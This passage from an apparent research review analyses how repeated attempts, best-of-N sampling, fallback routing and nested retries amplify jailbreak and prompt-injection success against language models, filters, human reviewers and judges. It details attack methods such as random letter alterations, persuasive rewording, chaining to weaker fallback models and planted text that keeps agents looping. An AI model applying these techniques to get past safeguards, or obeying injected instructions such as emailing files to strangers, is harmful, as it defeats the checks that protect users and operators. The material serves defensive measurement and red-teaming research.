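p⁵ / [p⁵ + (1 − p)⁵].

With retries, the attacker's chance of success is only 0.1% at p = 0.2, but at p = 0.6 it is 88.4%, compared with 7.8% when the shop tried once and gave up. Retrying removed the protection the shop got from giving up.

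*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) builds this trade-off into an algorithm. The algorithm uses k models, at least s of which should be safe, although nobody needs to know which ones. In each round, it draws an output from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability of that output under every model. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k. If one model would often write a piece of malicious code and the others almost never would, the s lowest values are close to zero and the algorithm almost certainly rejects the code. After R rounds without an acceptance, it returns nothing.

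Kalai and his co-authors prove that, with at most R rounds of sampling, the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The chance of getting no answer is (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the chance that a round ends in acceptance. Allowing more rounds therefore makes an answer more likely but weakens the limit on risk. If Z is 1%, going from 10 rounds to 100 cuts the chance of no answer from 90% to 37%, but raises the bound on risk from 10 times to 100 times the safest models' average.

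The guarantee is useful only if some of the models are safe on the given input. Kalai and colleagues expect it to work better against backdoors, which someone has to plant in each model separately, than against jailbreaks, since some jailbreaks work on many models. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that the algorithm returns nothing too often to be practical, and proposes a version that always answers eventually. That version relies on a record of the acceptance probabilities from failed rounds. As a separate safety measure, it excludes models that look unsafe on a task.

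### Retrying until a filter passes

In a more common design, one model writes a draft and one filter accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the model writes another draft. Let h be the share of drafts that are harmful and c the share of harmful drafts that the filter rejects. Suppose the filter never rejects a safe draft.

Each try can end in three ways. With probability h(1 − c) a harmful draft gets through, with probability 1 − h a safe draft gets through, and with probability hc the filter rejects the draft and the system tries again. The second try happens only after a rejection, so it adds hc × h(1 − c) to the chance of a leak. The third adds (hc)² × h(1 − c), and so on. With no limit on tries, the sum of this series is

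h(1 − c) / (1 − hc).

The table shows the chance of a leak for a filter that catches 95% of harmful drafts.

| Share of drafts that are harmful (h) | One try | Up to three tries | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 11.6% | 31.0% |
| 99% | 4.95% | 14.0% | 83.2% |

Ordinary requests rarely lead to harmful drafts, so they hardly ever trigger a second try, and a developer who tests the loop on normal traffic will see 0.05% in every column. An attacker raises h, the chance that a draft is harmful. At h = 99%, the filter still catches 95% of harmful drafts, but each catch starts another try, and only 1 draft in 100 is safe and ends the loop harmlessly. About 5 in 100 are harmful drafts that the filter misses, so the loop usually ends with a leak.

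When h is high and tries are unlimited, only a nearly perfect filter keeps leaks rare. At h = 99%, the filter would have to catch about 99.95% of harmful drafts to keep the chance of a leak below 5%, whereas 95% is enough with a single try. If h is 100%, the unlimited loop always ends in a leak unless the filter is perfect.

These figures assume that each draft is an independent draw with the same h, and that the filter has the same independent chance c of catching each harmful draft. If the filter instead catches every harmful draft for 95% of requests and none for the other 5%, the leak at h = 99% is 4.95% however many tries the system makes, because retries cannot leak harmful drafts on requests where the filter catches all of them. Real filters probably fall between these two cases. The loop also behaves differently if the system tells the model why its draft failed, because the model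 might then write something safer or reword the same content until it passes.

Using the average h is misleading here too, this time because it understates the leak. If half of all requests have h = 1% and half have h = 99%, the average is 50%, for which the table gives a leak of 4.8% with no limit on tries. The actual leak is 41.6%, the average of 0.05% for the first half and 83.2% for the second.

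When a person must approve an agent's actions, an attacker can retry until that person makes a mistake. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, simulated an agent that an attacker fully controls and that needs a reviewer's approval for its riskier actions. The simulated reviewer initially missed 10% of bad actions. When the agent could keep asking and there were no other defenses, it got a severe action approved in 92.6% of episodes, even with a reviewer who never tired. With any fatigue, the figure was 100%. The reviewer's error rates are assumptions, but repeated requests raise the chance of approval whenever the reviewer has a fixed chance of making a mistake.

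### Checks and scorers that make mistakes

The same ceiling appears without an attacker. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied systems that ask a model for programs until one passes a set of tests. It used the HumanEval coding benchmark's ordinary tests as the check, and a much more thorough set to determine which passing programs were correct.

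More tries raise the chance that some program passes, but not the chance that a passing program is correct. If 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, its accuracy can't exceed 80% even with unlimited tries, which is still below a strong model that is right 90% of the time on its first try. Stroebl and his co-authors found that weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed, so for many of them no number of tries could match a single try by GPT-4o.

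The share of wrong programs among those accepted rose with the number of tries. Programs for easy tasks pass within the first few tries, and on the hard tasks that remain, a program that passes is more likely to have passed by luck. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing cost nothing. This limit doesn't apply to a perfect check, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs, because a wrong answer never passes.

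Retry systems take the first output that passes the filter, while best-of-N sampling picks the highest-scoring of N outputs. Suppose that 1% of a model's outputs are harmful, pass the filter and score higher than any safe output. A single draw gives a harmful result 1% of the time. Best-of-N gives one whenever at least one such output is among the N, which happens 63% of the time with 100 draws and more than 99% of the time with 500.

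Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) prove a general version of this in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. If harmful outputs that pass the filter are more common than safe ones among the very highest scores, the chance of picking a harmful one approaches 100% as N grows. This can happen even if the filter and the scorer are both very accurate on average, because average accuracy is weak evidence of accuracy on the highest-scoring outputs.

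The next test used a realistic pipeline in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote 256 answers to each of 714 harmful requests. Llama Guard, a widely used safety filter, removed the answers it flagged as unsafe, and the Beaver scorer ranked the rest. The HarmBench classifier then judged the top-ranked answer. When the pipeline returned an answer, it was unsafe 9.1% of the time with one answer per request and 13.4% with 256. With a different scorer, Skywork, and the same answers and filter, the figure fell to 6.8%.

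At 256 draws, cases where only unsafe answers had passed the filter accounted for 1.6 percentage points with either scorer. Cases where an unsafe answer beat a safe one accounted for 11.7 points with Beaver and 5.3 with Skywork. Whether a larger N helped the attacker therefore depended on how the scorer ranked the unsafe answers that the filter missed. Even Beaver's effect is modest and far from the theorem's near-certainty. But nobody in this experiment tried to fool the scorer. An attacker who knows what it scores highly, such as a confident tone, could ask for harmful answers in that style.

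Scorers also select less reliably at large N on harmless tasks. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on school mathematics problems first rose and then fell as best-of-N sampling drew more answers, because the scorer increasingly picked answers that scored well due to its errors.

### Actions that selection cannot undo

A selection rule controls which output the system returns. If the outputs are only text, rejected ones do no harm because nobody sees them. But agents also act while they run, and when an action takes effect immediately, the attacker needs only one run to succeed, whichever run the rule selects. Suppose a developer runs five copies of an agent in parallel on the same task and keeps the run that a majority of checks prefers. A web page they all read contains an instruction to email a file to a stranger, and each copy independently obeys it with probability 0.2. The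 probability that at least one copy sends the email is 67.2%, and the stranger still has the file if the developer later discards that run.

The same problem arises without an attacker in systems that save time by guessing an agent's next step and starting it early, then discarding the work if the guess was wrong. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) would forbid early starts for steps such as sending an email or charging a card, however much time they might save. *Speculative Actions* (2025) would allow them only where the system can reverse a wrong guess, for example by restoring a saved copy or refunding an order.

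*Planarian* (2026) describes giving each run its own branch of the machine's state and rolling back the branches that fail. Rollback can undo deleted files and bad database entries inside the branch, but it cannot recall information that has already been sent out, and stealing information is often the attacker's whole aim. It is safer to have the parallel runs only propose actions that affect anything outside their branches, and to carry out the selected run's actions once it has been chosen.

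The same issue exists in ordinary web services. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter in its handbook for running large systems, describes hedged requests, in which a client that gets a slow response from one server sends the same request to others, takes the first response and cancels the rest. Cancelling the extra copies of a search query does no harm, but cancelling an agent's task cannot reverse a payment the agent has already made.

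### Retries inside retries

Software usually has several layers, and each may have its own retry rule. An agent's tool might try a model call up to three times, the agent might try each use of the tool three times, and a job scheduler might run the whole agent three times. If every failure passes up through all the layers, one task can lead to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 model calls, although nobody set a limit higher than three. An attack that succeeds on 1% of calls would then succeed on 23.8% of tasks.

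Google warns against retrying at several layers of a system because the retries multiply and overload servers. In its example, three layers each make four attempts, so a single click can send 64 requests to an overloaded database. If each attempt at an attack had an independent 1% chance of success, 64 attempts would give the attacker a 47.4% chance of succeeding at least once. Google recommends retrying at only one layer and setting a retry budget for the whole server, such as 60 a minute, after which the server stops retrying failed requests.

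AI services also nest retries. LiteLLM is software that sends a company's requests to models from many providers. A sample configuration in LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* retries a failed call three times on one model before moving to another. If the second model also gets three retries, one request can lead to eight calls.

Most of these calls don't help an attacker. If the connection fails before the request reaches the model, or an overloaded provider rejects it, the model produces no output. The attacker gets all 27 or 64 tries only if each layer also retries after the model safely refuses.

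### Conditions for amplification

All of these cases fit one formula. Let p be the chance that a single try produces a harmful result and gets it past every check. Let t be the chance that a failed try leads to another one. If the tries are otherwise alike, the attacker succeeds within N tries with probability

p × [1 − ((1 − p)t)^N] / [1 − (1 − p)t].

This reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^N when t = 1, the formula for an attacker who always tries again, and to p when t = 0. For an attack that succeeds on 1% of tries, with a limit of ten tries, the overall success rate is 9.6% at t = 1, 6.3% at t = 0.9 and 2.0% at t = 0.5.

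The formula assumes that p stays the same, which requires the hostile input, such as an instruction on a web page, to be present on every try. In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026), agents that explored several plans at once were about as vulnerable as agents that revised a single plan after each failure, because the attacker's text reached all the branches. If the system removes the suspicious page before retrying, p drops to zero for the later tries and retrying does not help the attacker.

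The value of t depends mostly on what triggers a retry. Google advises programmers not to retry permanent errors, since the same request will fail again. A language model's refusal is often not permanent, because the next draw may be different. Operators may also see a refusal as a fault, since safety filters sometimes block legitimate work. Several services therefore treat refusals as a reason to try another model. OpenRouter, another service that passes requests to many models, moves to the next model in the customer's list by default after any error, including a moderation flag, according to its *Model Fallbacks*. LiteLLM provides a sample rule that sends the request to a different model if the reply contains a refusal phrase.

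When a retry goes to a different model, each attempt has its own p. If an attack works 0.1% of the time on the first model and 5% on the fallback, it works on at least one of them 5.1% of the time. The attacker gets roughly the success rate of the weakest model in the chain, without having to know which one it is.

Anthropic offers a more restricted version, which sends a request to another of its models when a safety classifier declines it. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, customers can name up to three fallback models from a permitted list or let Anthropic choose one for each type of refusal, though for some types the refusal stands. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists two permitted models for Claude Fable 5.1, both older Claude Opus models. Anthropic adjusts each model's safeguards to its capability, so an answer from a weaker model may also be less dangerous. The UK AI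 Security Institute's testing software supports the same feature, according to its *Fallbacks* page. A safety test run with fallback on measures the whole chain of models, not just the first.

Failures can also have consequences for the attacker, which lowers t too. If each failed try has a 10% chance of getting the attacker's account closed, t is 0.9, and an attack with a 1% chance of success per try succeeds only 9.2% of the time overall, even with no limit on tries. Without that risk, it would be certain to succeed eventually. Failures in a loop inside the defender's own system usually carry no penalty for the attacker, since the operator pays for the extra calls and may never look at them. Anthropic charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, including those about biological harm, to hinder large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It does not charge for early refusals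 about cyberattacks, where false alarms are presumably more common, but every attempt counts towards the customer's rate limit.

The attacker also needs a check that sometimes fails and a goal that one success can achieve. One success is enough to steal a file, but not to win a majority vote. If the check is perfect, the chance p that a try succeeds is zero, and no number of tries helps.

The defender does not always control the limit N. *LoopTrap* (2026) describes planted text that convinces an agent its task is unfinished. The text refers to details of the task and suggests more things to verify, and it made agents take two to four times as many steps. Each step is another call to the model, possibly with the hostile text still in its context. A limit would hold if the software enforced it by counting calls, but not if it relied on the agent to decide when it is done.

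### Missing measurements from real systems

No one appears to have published a measurement of how much a production retry loop raises attack success. Providers document what triggers a retry and what it costs, but not how often a retry has replaced a refusal with a harmful answer.

The closest figure comes from laboratory tests by Aljumaily and colleagues on a small open model. The success rates they measured imply about a 94% chance that resending the same injected prompt succeeds at least once in ten tries. No one observed a running loop in this case, and the model was already easy to hijack. In their simulations, a persistent attacker also defeated every defence based on prompts and detectors within 25 attempts. The simulations assume that these defences weaken as the attacker continues, but the larger of the two real models they tested did not fit that assumption. It obeyed none of the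 attacks when text was marked as untrusted and a detector was in place, although the attacker never adapted.

Operators already have much of the data they would need to measure how many harmful answers the loop adds. LiteLLM logs how many fallbacks each request went through and which model the customer originally asked for, and Anthropic's responses list every attempt. An operator could sample requests that one model refused and a later attempt answered, have people judge how many of the answers were harmful, and compare that number with the number of harmful answers given at the first attempt.

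## Experiments that repeat a forbidden request many times

Most of the evidence on repeated attempts comes from experiments in which researchers play the attacker. In the best-known one, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (December 2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues sent each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench up to 10,000 times, with new random changes to the letters each time that left the request readable to a person. They stopped repeating a request as soon as GPT-4o, which served as the judge, rated an answer harmful.

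The software ignored answers of 50 words or fewer and answers that merely restated the request, because the judge often flagged these by mistake. The researchers then read the remaining flagged answers and rejected the false alarms. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained information relevant to the request, even if the information was incomplete.

| Model | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 | Cost of the full run |
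|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% | $321 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% | $1,311 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% | $866 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% | $1,352 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% | $2,167 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% | $3,428 |

These models are all old now, but some looked very safe in an ordinary test. When the team sent each request once in its original wording, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to one in 159 (0.6%), and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave none.

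A run of 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o cost about $9, and raising the success rate from 49% to 89% cost 100 times as much. On the cheapest models, judging the answers accounted for 95% of the cost, so attackers who read the answers themselves would pay much less.

The attack also worked against circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to produce gibberish when it starts to write something harmful. It succeeded on 52% of the requests to a Llama model with this defence, compared with 94% on one without it.

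The attack also worked with images and speech. For images, the team wrote each request into a picture and varied the font, colours and position. After 7,200 attempts, this had succeeded on 56% of the requests with GPT-4o, compared with 87% for text. For speech, the team varied features such as speed, pitch and background noise, and succeeded on between 59% and 87% of the requests with four models.

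### Weak spots and lucky replies

An altered request may succeed because the alteration exploits a weak spot in the model's safety training, or because random sampling happens to produce an unlikely reply. Hughes and colleagues ran several tests that help distinguish these explanations.

Researchers sent the original wording 500 times at temperature 1 to measure the effect of resampling alone. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 24% of requests succeeded at least once in 500 altered attempts, about 3.5 times the rate for plain resampling. Altering the requests raised success 3.5-fold on one of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 22-fold on the other, but the paper's text and its cost table disagree about which model had the larger gain. If the table is right, it was Sonnet, where success rose from about 2.5% of requests with plain resampling to 56% with altered versions.

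They also kept the alterations and set the temperature to 0. After 10,000 attempts, the success rate was 0.7 percentage points lower than at temperature 1 on Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 points lower on Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the other text models in between. Without alterations, 500 attempts at temperature 0 barely raised the success rate on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. Most of the useful variation therefore comes from the alterations, and random sampling adds to it.

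Finally, the researchers took altered requests that had succeeded once and sent each one another 100 times. At temperature 1, these prompts worked again 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 45% on Claude 3 Opus, 26% on GPT-4o mini, 24% on GPT-4o and about 15% on each of the two Gemini models. The six figures average 29%, although different summaries in the paper give 20%, 30% and 32%.

Is 29% high or low? Suppose that for a given request each alteration has its own success rate p, as in Biroli's barrier model. Alterations with a high p are more likely to be the ones that succeed, so the chance that a successful prompt works again is

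E[p²] / E[p],

where E is the average over alterations. If every alteration had a p of 0.3%, the attacker would need about 333 attempts on average, and the successful prompt would work again only 0.3% of the time. If 1% of alterations had a p of 30% and the rest had a p of zero, the attacker would also need about 333 attempts, but the successful prompt would work again 30% of the time.

The measured rates therefore suggest that long searches mostly end by finding a rare weak spot. They don't prove it, because easy requests, where almost any version works fairly often, raise the average.

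An attacker who has found a good alteration still depends partly on luck. When the team sent the successful prompts again at temperature 0, where the decoder always takes the top-scoring token, most of them worked either nearly every time or almost never, and the average success rate was 33%. So roughly a third of these prompts get a harmful answer without random sampling, while the others had also needed a lucky draw.

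The prompts that work have no obvious pattern. Hughes and colleagues found no significant link between the kind of alteration that worked and the content of the request, and the models could not describe a difference between successful and failed versions. Blocking every prompt that had worked would probably help a developer little, since others would work in the next run.

Requests that take many attempts on one model tend to take many on others. When the researchers ranked the requests by how many attempts each one took, the rankings for different models usually had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8. Repeated runs on GPT-4o mini with different random seeds had correlations of 0.78 and 0.86, so another model's ranking is almost as good a guide as a second run on the same model. The model with circuit breakers was an exception, with correlations of only 0.3 to 0.5, which suggests that this defence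 protects against different requests than ordinary safety training does.

These experiments assume that the attempts differ. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Depth, Not Breadth* that this was not true of part of their own experiment. They had sent one fixed prompt 100 times to a model at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, so the 100 attempts were nearly identical. They repeated the work at temperature 1 and now recommend counting the distinct replies to each request.

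### Better prompts or more replies

An attacker with limited resources can use them to improve a prompt or to sample more replies to the prompt they already have. Many attacks focus almost entirely on improving the prompt. GCG, for example, normally samples only one reply, at the end of its long search.

*Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) compares the computation needed for attack steps and for sampling replies on four small open models. One step of GCG's search takes about as much computation as 92 replies of 256 tokens each. A step of AutoDAN takes about as much as 322 replies, and a step of PAIR, in which one model keeps rewriting the request after reading the target's answers, about as much as 35. An attacker who has already run 250 steps of GCG can therefore draw another 100 replies with about as much computation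 as one more step.

Sampling more replies to each request greatly raises the success rate. After 250 steps of GCG, the rate on Llama 3.1 8B was 37% with one reply per request and 79% with 50. On Gemma 3 1B, it rose from 20% to 87%, so Gemma appears safer than Llama 3.1 when tested with one reply but less safe with 50. On a version of Llama 2 7B with extra safety training, the rate rose from 4% to 52%.

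Beyer and colleagues then looked for the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between search steps and replies. Drawing 100 to 200 replies and cutting the number of search steps was the best way to match the usual attack's results, and in some cases it reduced the total computation by a factor of 100. With the same computation as the usual attack, extra replies raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points. When the attacker wanted more harmful answers, the best number of replies was close to 500, the most the researchers tried.

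Part of the reason is that most of the searches did little to improve the prompts. Of the five attacks, only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently produced later prompts that worked better than the first one. Some attacks that appear to learn from their failures may therefore owe much of their success to the extra replies they sample. Where the search did help, it reduced refusals, but the answers that followed were no more likely to be seriously harmful.

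Sampling more replies has limits. Resampling the original requests on Llama 3.1 8B had a success rate of 46% with 50 replies and 65% with 1,000. A variant of GCG reached 64% with five search steps and 50 replies, which took about as much compute as sampling 510 replies, assuming its steps use the same compute as ordinary GCG's. Raising the temperature also couldn't replace a better prompt, because success peaked near a temperature of 1 and then dropped sharply as the replies became incoherent.

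Random alterations also work better when the attacker starts from a stronger prompt. Hughes and colleagues put a fixed jailbreak text in front of each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On its own, this text succeeded on 6.3% of the requests. When they altered the text and the request together, they reached a 74% success rate in 218 attempts, compared with 6,000 attempts without the text.

Zhang and colleagues found an even stronger effect against SAGE, a defence that tells the model to assess a request before answering it. They tested 100 HarmBench requests on each of three small open models. Random letter changes succeeded for at most 3% of the requests in 100 attempts. A prompt that disguised the request as a programming task succeeded in at most 4.7% of single attempts. But when they sent the same prompt 100 times, it succeeded for 67% of the requests on Llama 3.1 8B, 22% on Qwen2.5-7B and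 15% on Gemma-2-9B.

Many of these successes were of little practical use to an attacker. When Zhang and colleagues counted only answers with operationally useful details, the figures fell to 24%, 8% and 1%.

### How false alarms accumulate

Attack experiments count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of the N replies as harmful, so the chance of a false alarm rises with N, as does the chance of a real success. A judge that wrongly flags one safe reply in 1,000 would look excellent in an ordinary test, but its chance of raising at least one false alarm is 9.5% over 100 safe replies and almost 100% over 10,000.

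The problem is worst for hard requests. Suppose this judge never misses a harmful answer. On an easy request, where 10% of attempts really succeed, about 99% of its flags are correct. On a hard request, where one attempt in 10,000 really succeeds, only about 9% of its flags are correct. Successes recorded late in a long run are therefore the least trustworthy.

If the attack stops at the first flagged answer, false alarms can also make a model look safer than it is. A reviewer later rejects that answer, but the attack has already stopped without using its remaining attempts. Hughes and colleagues blame this for the apparent plateau in their results for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.

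*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) examined how common such errors are. The researchers had people label 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful in attacks on four open models. They then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and these judges did only slightly better than chance. That result overstates the problem for ordinary use, because flagged answers include hardly any plain refusals, which are easy to classify. But it still matters for measuring attack success, which depends on the flagged answers.

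The share of the original flags that were wrong is unclear because the counts in *A Coin Flip for Safety* imply 78%, while the percentages printed beside them give 22%.

Schwinn and colleagues' correction for false alarms affected best-of-N jailbreaking most. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks before the correction and the lowest afterwards. The correction multiplies the success rate by the share of flags that are right. This lowers the rate too much for requests with many flagged answers, since the attack succeeds if even one flag is right. If 30% of flags are right and the errors are independent, five flags on the same request have an 83% chance of including at least one real success.

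Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged answers per request. This helps less if the judge keeps wrongly flagging the same style of answer. Reading the answers is more reliable. Hughes's team did this, so this criticism applies less to the 2024 results than to experiments that rely on a judge alone.

Human reading also shows that repeated sampling produces some real successes. Nguyen and colleagues, whose two judges disagreed widely about Llama 2-7B, also used a trained classifier, which counted successes on 80% of the requests. One of the researchers inspected the answers and found real successes on about 42% of the requests. This check was informal, but its result is close to the 50% from their strictest judge.

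*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) tested four attacks on five open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Its all-or-nothing standard counts an attack as successful only if the judge gives ten harmful verdicts in a row. Requiring ten verdicts instead of one cut success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. The success rate of the PAIR attack, for example, fell from 96% to 80%.

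The drop seems to come from the judge rather than from many jailbreaks working once and then failing, because it disappeared completely when Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to 0. One attack's ten-verdict success rate was 86% at a judge temperature of 0 and 32% at a temperature of 1. The test in which Hughes's team sent successful prompts to the model again is better evidence of whether a jailbreak keeps working.

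A judge at temperature 0 can repeat a wrong verdict as consistently as a right one. Requiring ten identical verdicts in a row filters out borderline answers, on which its verdicts vary, but not answers that it misclassifies every time.

### Newer tests and current models

Zhang and colleagues repeated the original attack in July 2026 on the same three small open models, this time without a defence. After 100 attempts per request, random letter changes had succeeded on 89% of the requests for Llama 3.1 8B, 92% for Qwen2.5-7B and 62% for Gemma-2-9B. On Gemma, 4.3% of individual attempts succeeded. If all the requests had been equally hard, 100 attempts at that rate would have succeeded on nearly 99% of them rather than 62%, so the requests varied widely in difficulty in this replication too.

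Current frontier models are much harder to jailbreak with simply disguised requests. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests, and a later revision added Fable 5.1. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

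| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, success per attempt | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, success per request | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Tree search, success per request | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

The fixed disguises include codes, ciphers and standard role-play templates. The persuasive rewording gives the model a plausible reason to help. In the tree search, an attacking model writes several versions of the request, reads the replies and develops the most promising versions for up to three rounds.

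Success rates differed most between the models for persuasion attacks. These attacks succeeded about 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on the older Fable 5, though the exact ratio is uncertain because Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1. Fable 5's rates were also low partly because it returned an empty reply to 44% of the persuasion and tree-search attacks. Among the attacks that got a reply, tree search succeeded roughly 10% of the time on both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

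The judge panel also rejected many apparent successes. Franco ran PAIR on Opus 4.8 with up to 96 attempts per request, and the panel confirmed only 15.5% of the answers flagged as successes during the attack. False alarms that accumulate over repeated attempts may explain part of this low rate, but not all of it, because the panel confirmed about 55% of flagged answers both for persuasion, which makes one attempt, and for tree search, which makes many.

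Franco tried six disguises on each of 7,826 requests, for roughly 47,000 attempts per model. On Opus 4.8, these attempts produced 80 harmful answers, on at most 1% of the requests. Franco concludes that disguises alone are no longer a viable attack on frontier models. This is reasonable for an attacker who tries each disguise once, but the experiment provides little evidence about large N because no request received more than six attempts.

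The success rate after 1,000 attempts per request would depend on how much the chance of success varies between requests. If every request had the same 0.17% chance per attempt, 1,000 attempts would break 82% of them. If those 80 successes all came from a small group of weak requests and the rest had no chance of success, the total would stay near 1%. Six attempts per request are too few to show which is the case.

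The adaptive attacks mostly succeeded early or not at all. About half of the tree search's successes on the two Fable models came in the first of its three rounds, and Franco infers that further rounds help the attacker little. But we would also expect early successes when some requests are much easier than others, and later attempts can still add to them. In the 2024 experiment, more than half of the successes on Claude 3.5 Sonnet came in the first 1% of attempts, and the remaining 99% still raised the success rate from 41% to 78%.

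Hughes and colleagues suggested that their attack might eventually succeed on any request, though they wanted tests at much larger N to confirm it. In their own tests, half of the requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro still failed after 10,000 attempts. The suggestion is neither confirmed nor refuted for current models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to a third of the requests within 50 altered attempts, so Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are probably much harder targets, and an attacker would need far more attempts or a better starting prompt. But Sonnet also looked almost perfectly safe when the researchers asked only once.

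Nobody appears to have published a test of a current frontier model with thousands of attempts per request. Repeating the 2024 experiment in full could take up to 1.59 million calls per model, and Franco abandoned even the PAIR attack on Fable 5.1 because of its cost. Monteuuis and colleagues left out commercial models because such tests would probably violate the providers' terms of service, and Schwinn and colleagues did so partly because sending harmful text to these models often got accounts suspended. The success rates in these experiments do not account for suspensions, which would also hinder a real attacker.

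## Predicting success at large numbers of attempts from small tests

An attacker with a script may make thousands of attempts at a single request, but few developers could make 10,000 attempts at every test request for each new version of a model. Researchers have therefore tried to predict ASR@1,000 or ASR@10,000 from much smaller tests.

The simplest method takes the success rate observed on each request as its true p and puts it into 1 − (1 − p)^N. This fails because it treats every request that no attempt has broken yet as unbreakable. Suppose every request has a true p of 0.1%. After 100 attempts each, about 90% of the requests will show no success, so the method sets their p to zero. Most of the others will show one success, so the method sets their p to 1%, which implies near-certain success within 1,000 attempts. It therefore predicts an ASR@1,000 of about 9.5%, when the true figure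 is 63.2%. When N is ten times the number of test attempts per request, the method in effect predicts that no more requests will break.

### Extending the curve

Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law for −log ASR (attack success rate) to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict success at 10,000. For text attacks, the predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. Success against the six commercial models they attacked rose by about 15 points on average between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, so predicting no change would have produced roughly three times the error. Predictions for 7,200 attempts were off by an average of 6.3 points for image attacks and 2.5 for speech attacks.

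The forecasts were consistently too low for models on which the attack's final success rate was high. On some models, such as GPT-4o, −log ASR fell slightly faster than the straight line, as it would if the exponent drifted upwards in the way Biroli describes. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release a model that is less safe than forecast.

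This test may also have been easier than a real forecast. Hughes's team ran one series of attempts per request, stopping at the first success, and simulated other runs by reshuffling the results. If they reshuffled the full run, as their description suggests, a request that first succeeded on attempt 5,000 would succeed within the first 1,000 attempts in about a fifth of the simulated runs. A developer who had stopped after 1,000 real attempts would not have seen that success.

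Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, argue on statistical grounds against fitting a line to the curve at all. The points on the curve all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent measurements, and some are noisier than others. The curve's early slope may also differ from its later slope. Suppose the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is 0.9/N + 0.1/N^0.2. The first term dominates at small N and the second at large N. A line through the points at one and ten attempts predicts that 0.4% of requests will remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts, but the true share is 2.6%.

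Kazdan and his co-authors estimate how p varies across requests and use that distribution to derive the curve. They also spend most of their attempts on the hardest requests. A request with a p of 25% and one with a p of 75% will both succeed long before 1,000 attempts, so telling them apart does not improve the forecast. In simulations, focusing on the hardest requests helped most when the set contained a few very hard requests and many easy ones. On real data, they could not clearly separate the benefit of this focus from that of the better fit.

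### The SABER estimator

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng and colleagues use a similar fit in a method they call SABER. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution across requests and choose the α and β that make the observed numbers of successes most likely. A request with no successes in 100 attempts then has a low expected p, but not zero. For random letter changes on GPT-4.1-mini, they fitted α = 0.37 and β = 2.14, so the expected p after 100 failed attempts is α/(α + β + 100), or about 0.36%.

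The version that usually worked best starts from the success rate measured after n attempts. The share of unbroken requests is about C × N^(−α) at large N, so dividing its value at N by its value at n cancels C. This gives

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

The random letter changes had broken about 77.2% of the requests after 100 attempts. For 1,000 attempts, the formula gives

1 − (1 − 0.772) × (100/1,000)^0.37 = 1 − 0.228 × 0.427 = 90.3%.

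Under this forecast, 42.7% of the requests that survived the first 100 attempts would also survive the next 900. Feng and colleagues re-estimated α from 100 attempts in each of five runs. Their forecasts averaged 89.4%, and the measured result was 92.6%.

The three attacks tested included Jailbreak-R1, a model trained to rewrite forbidden requests. The table shows the results with the HarmBench classifier as the judge.

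| Attack and model | Simple formula | SABER | Measured ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini | 63.4% | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| ADV-LLM, Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random letter changes, GPT-4.1-mini | 77.2% | 89.4% | 92.6% |
| Random letter changes, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 96.4% | 97.6% |
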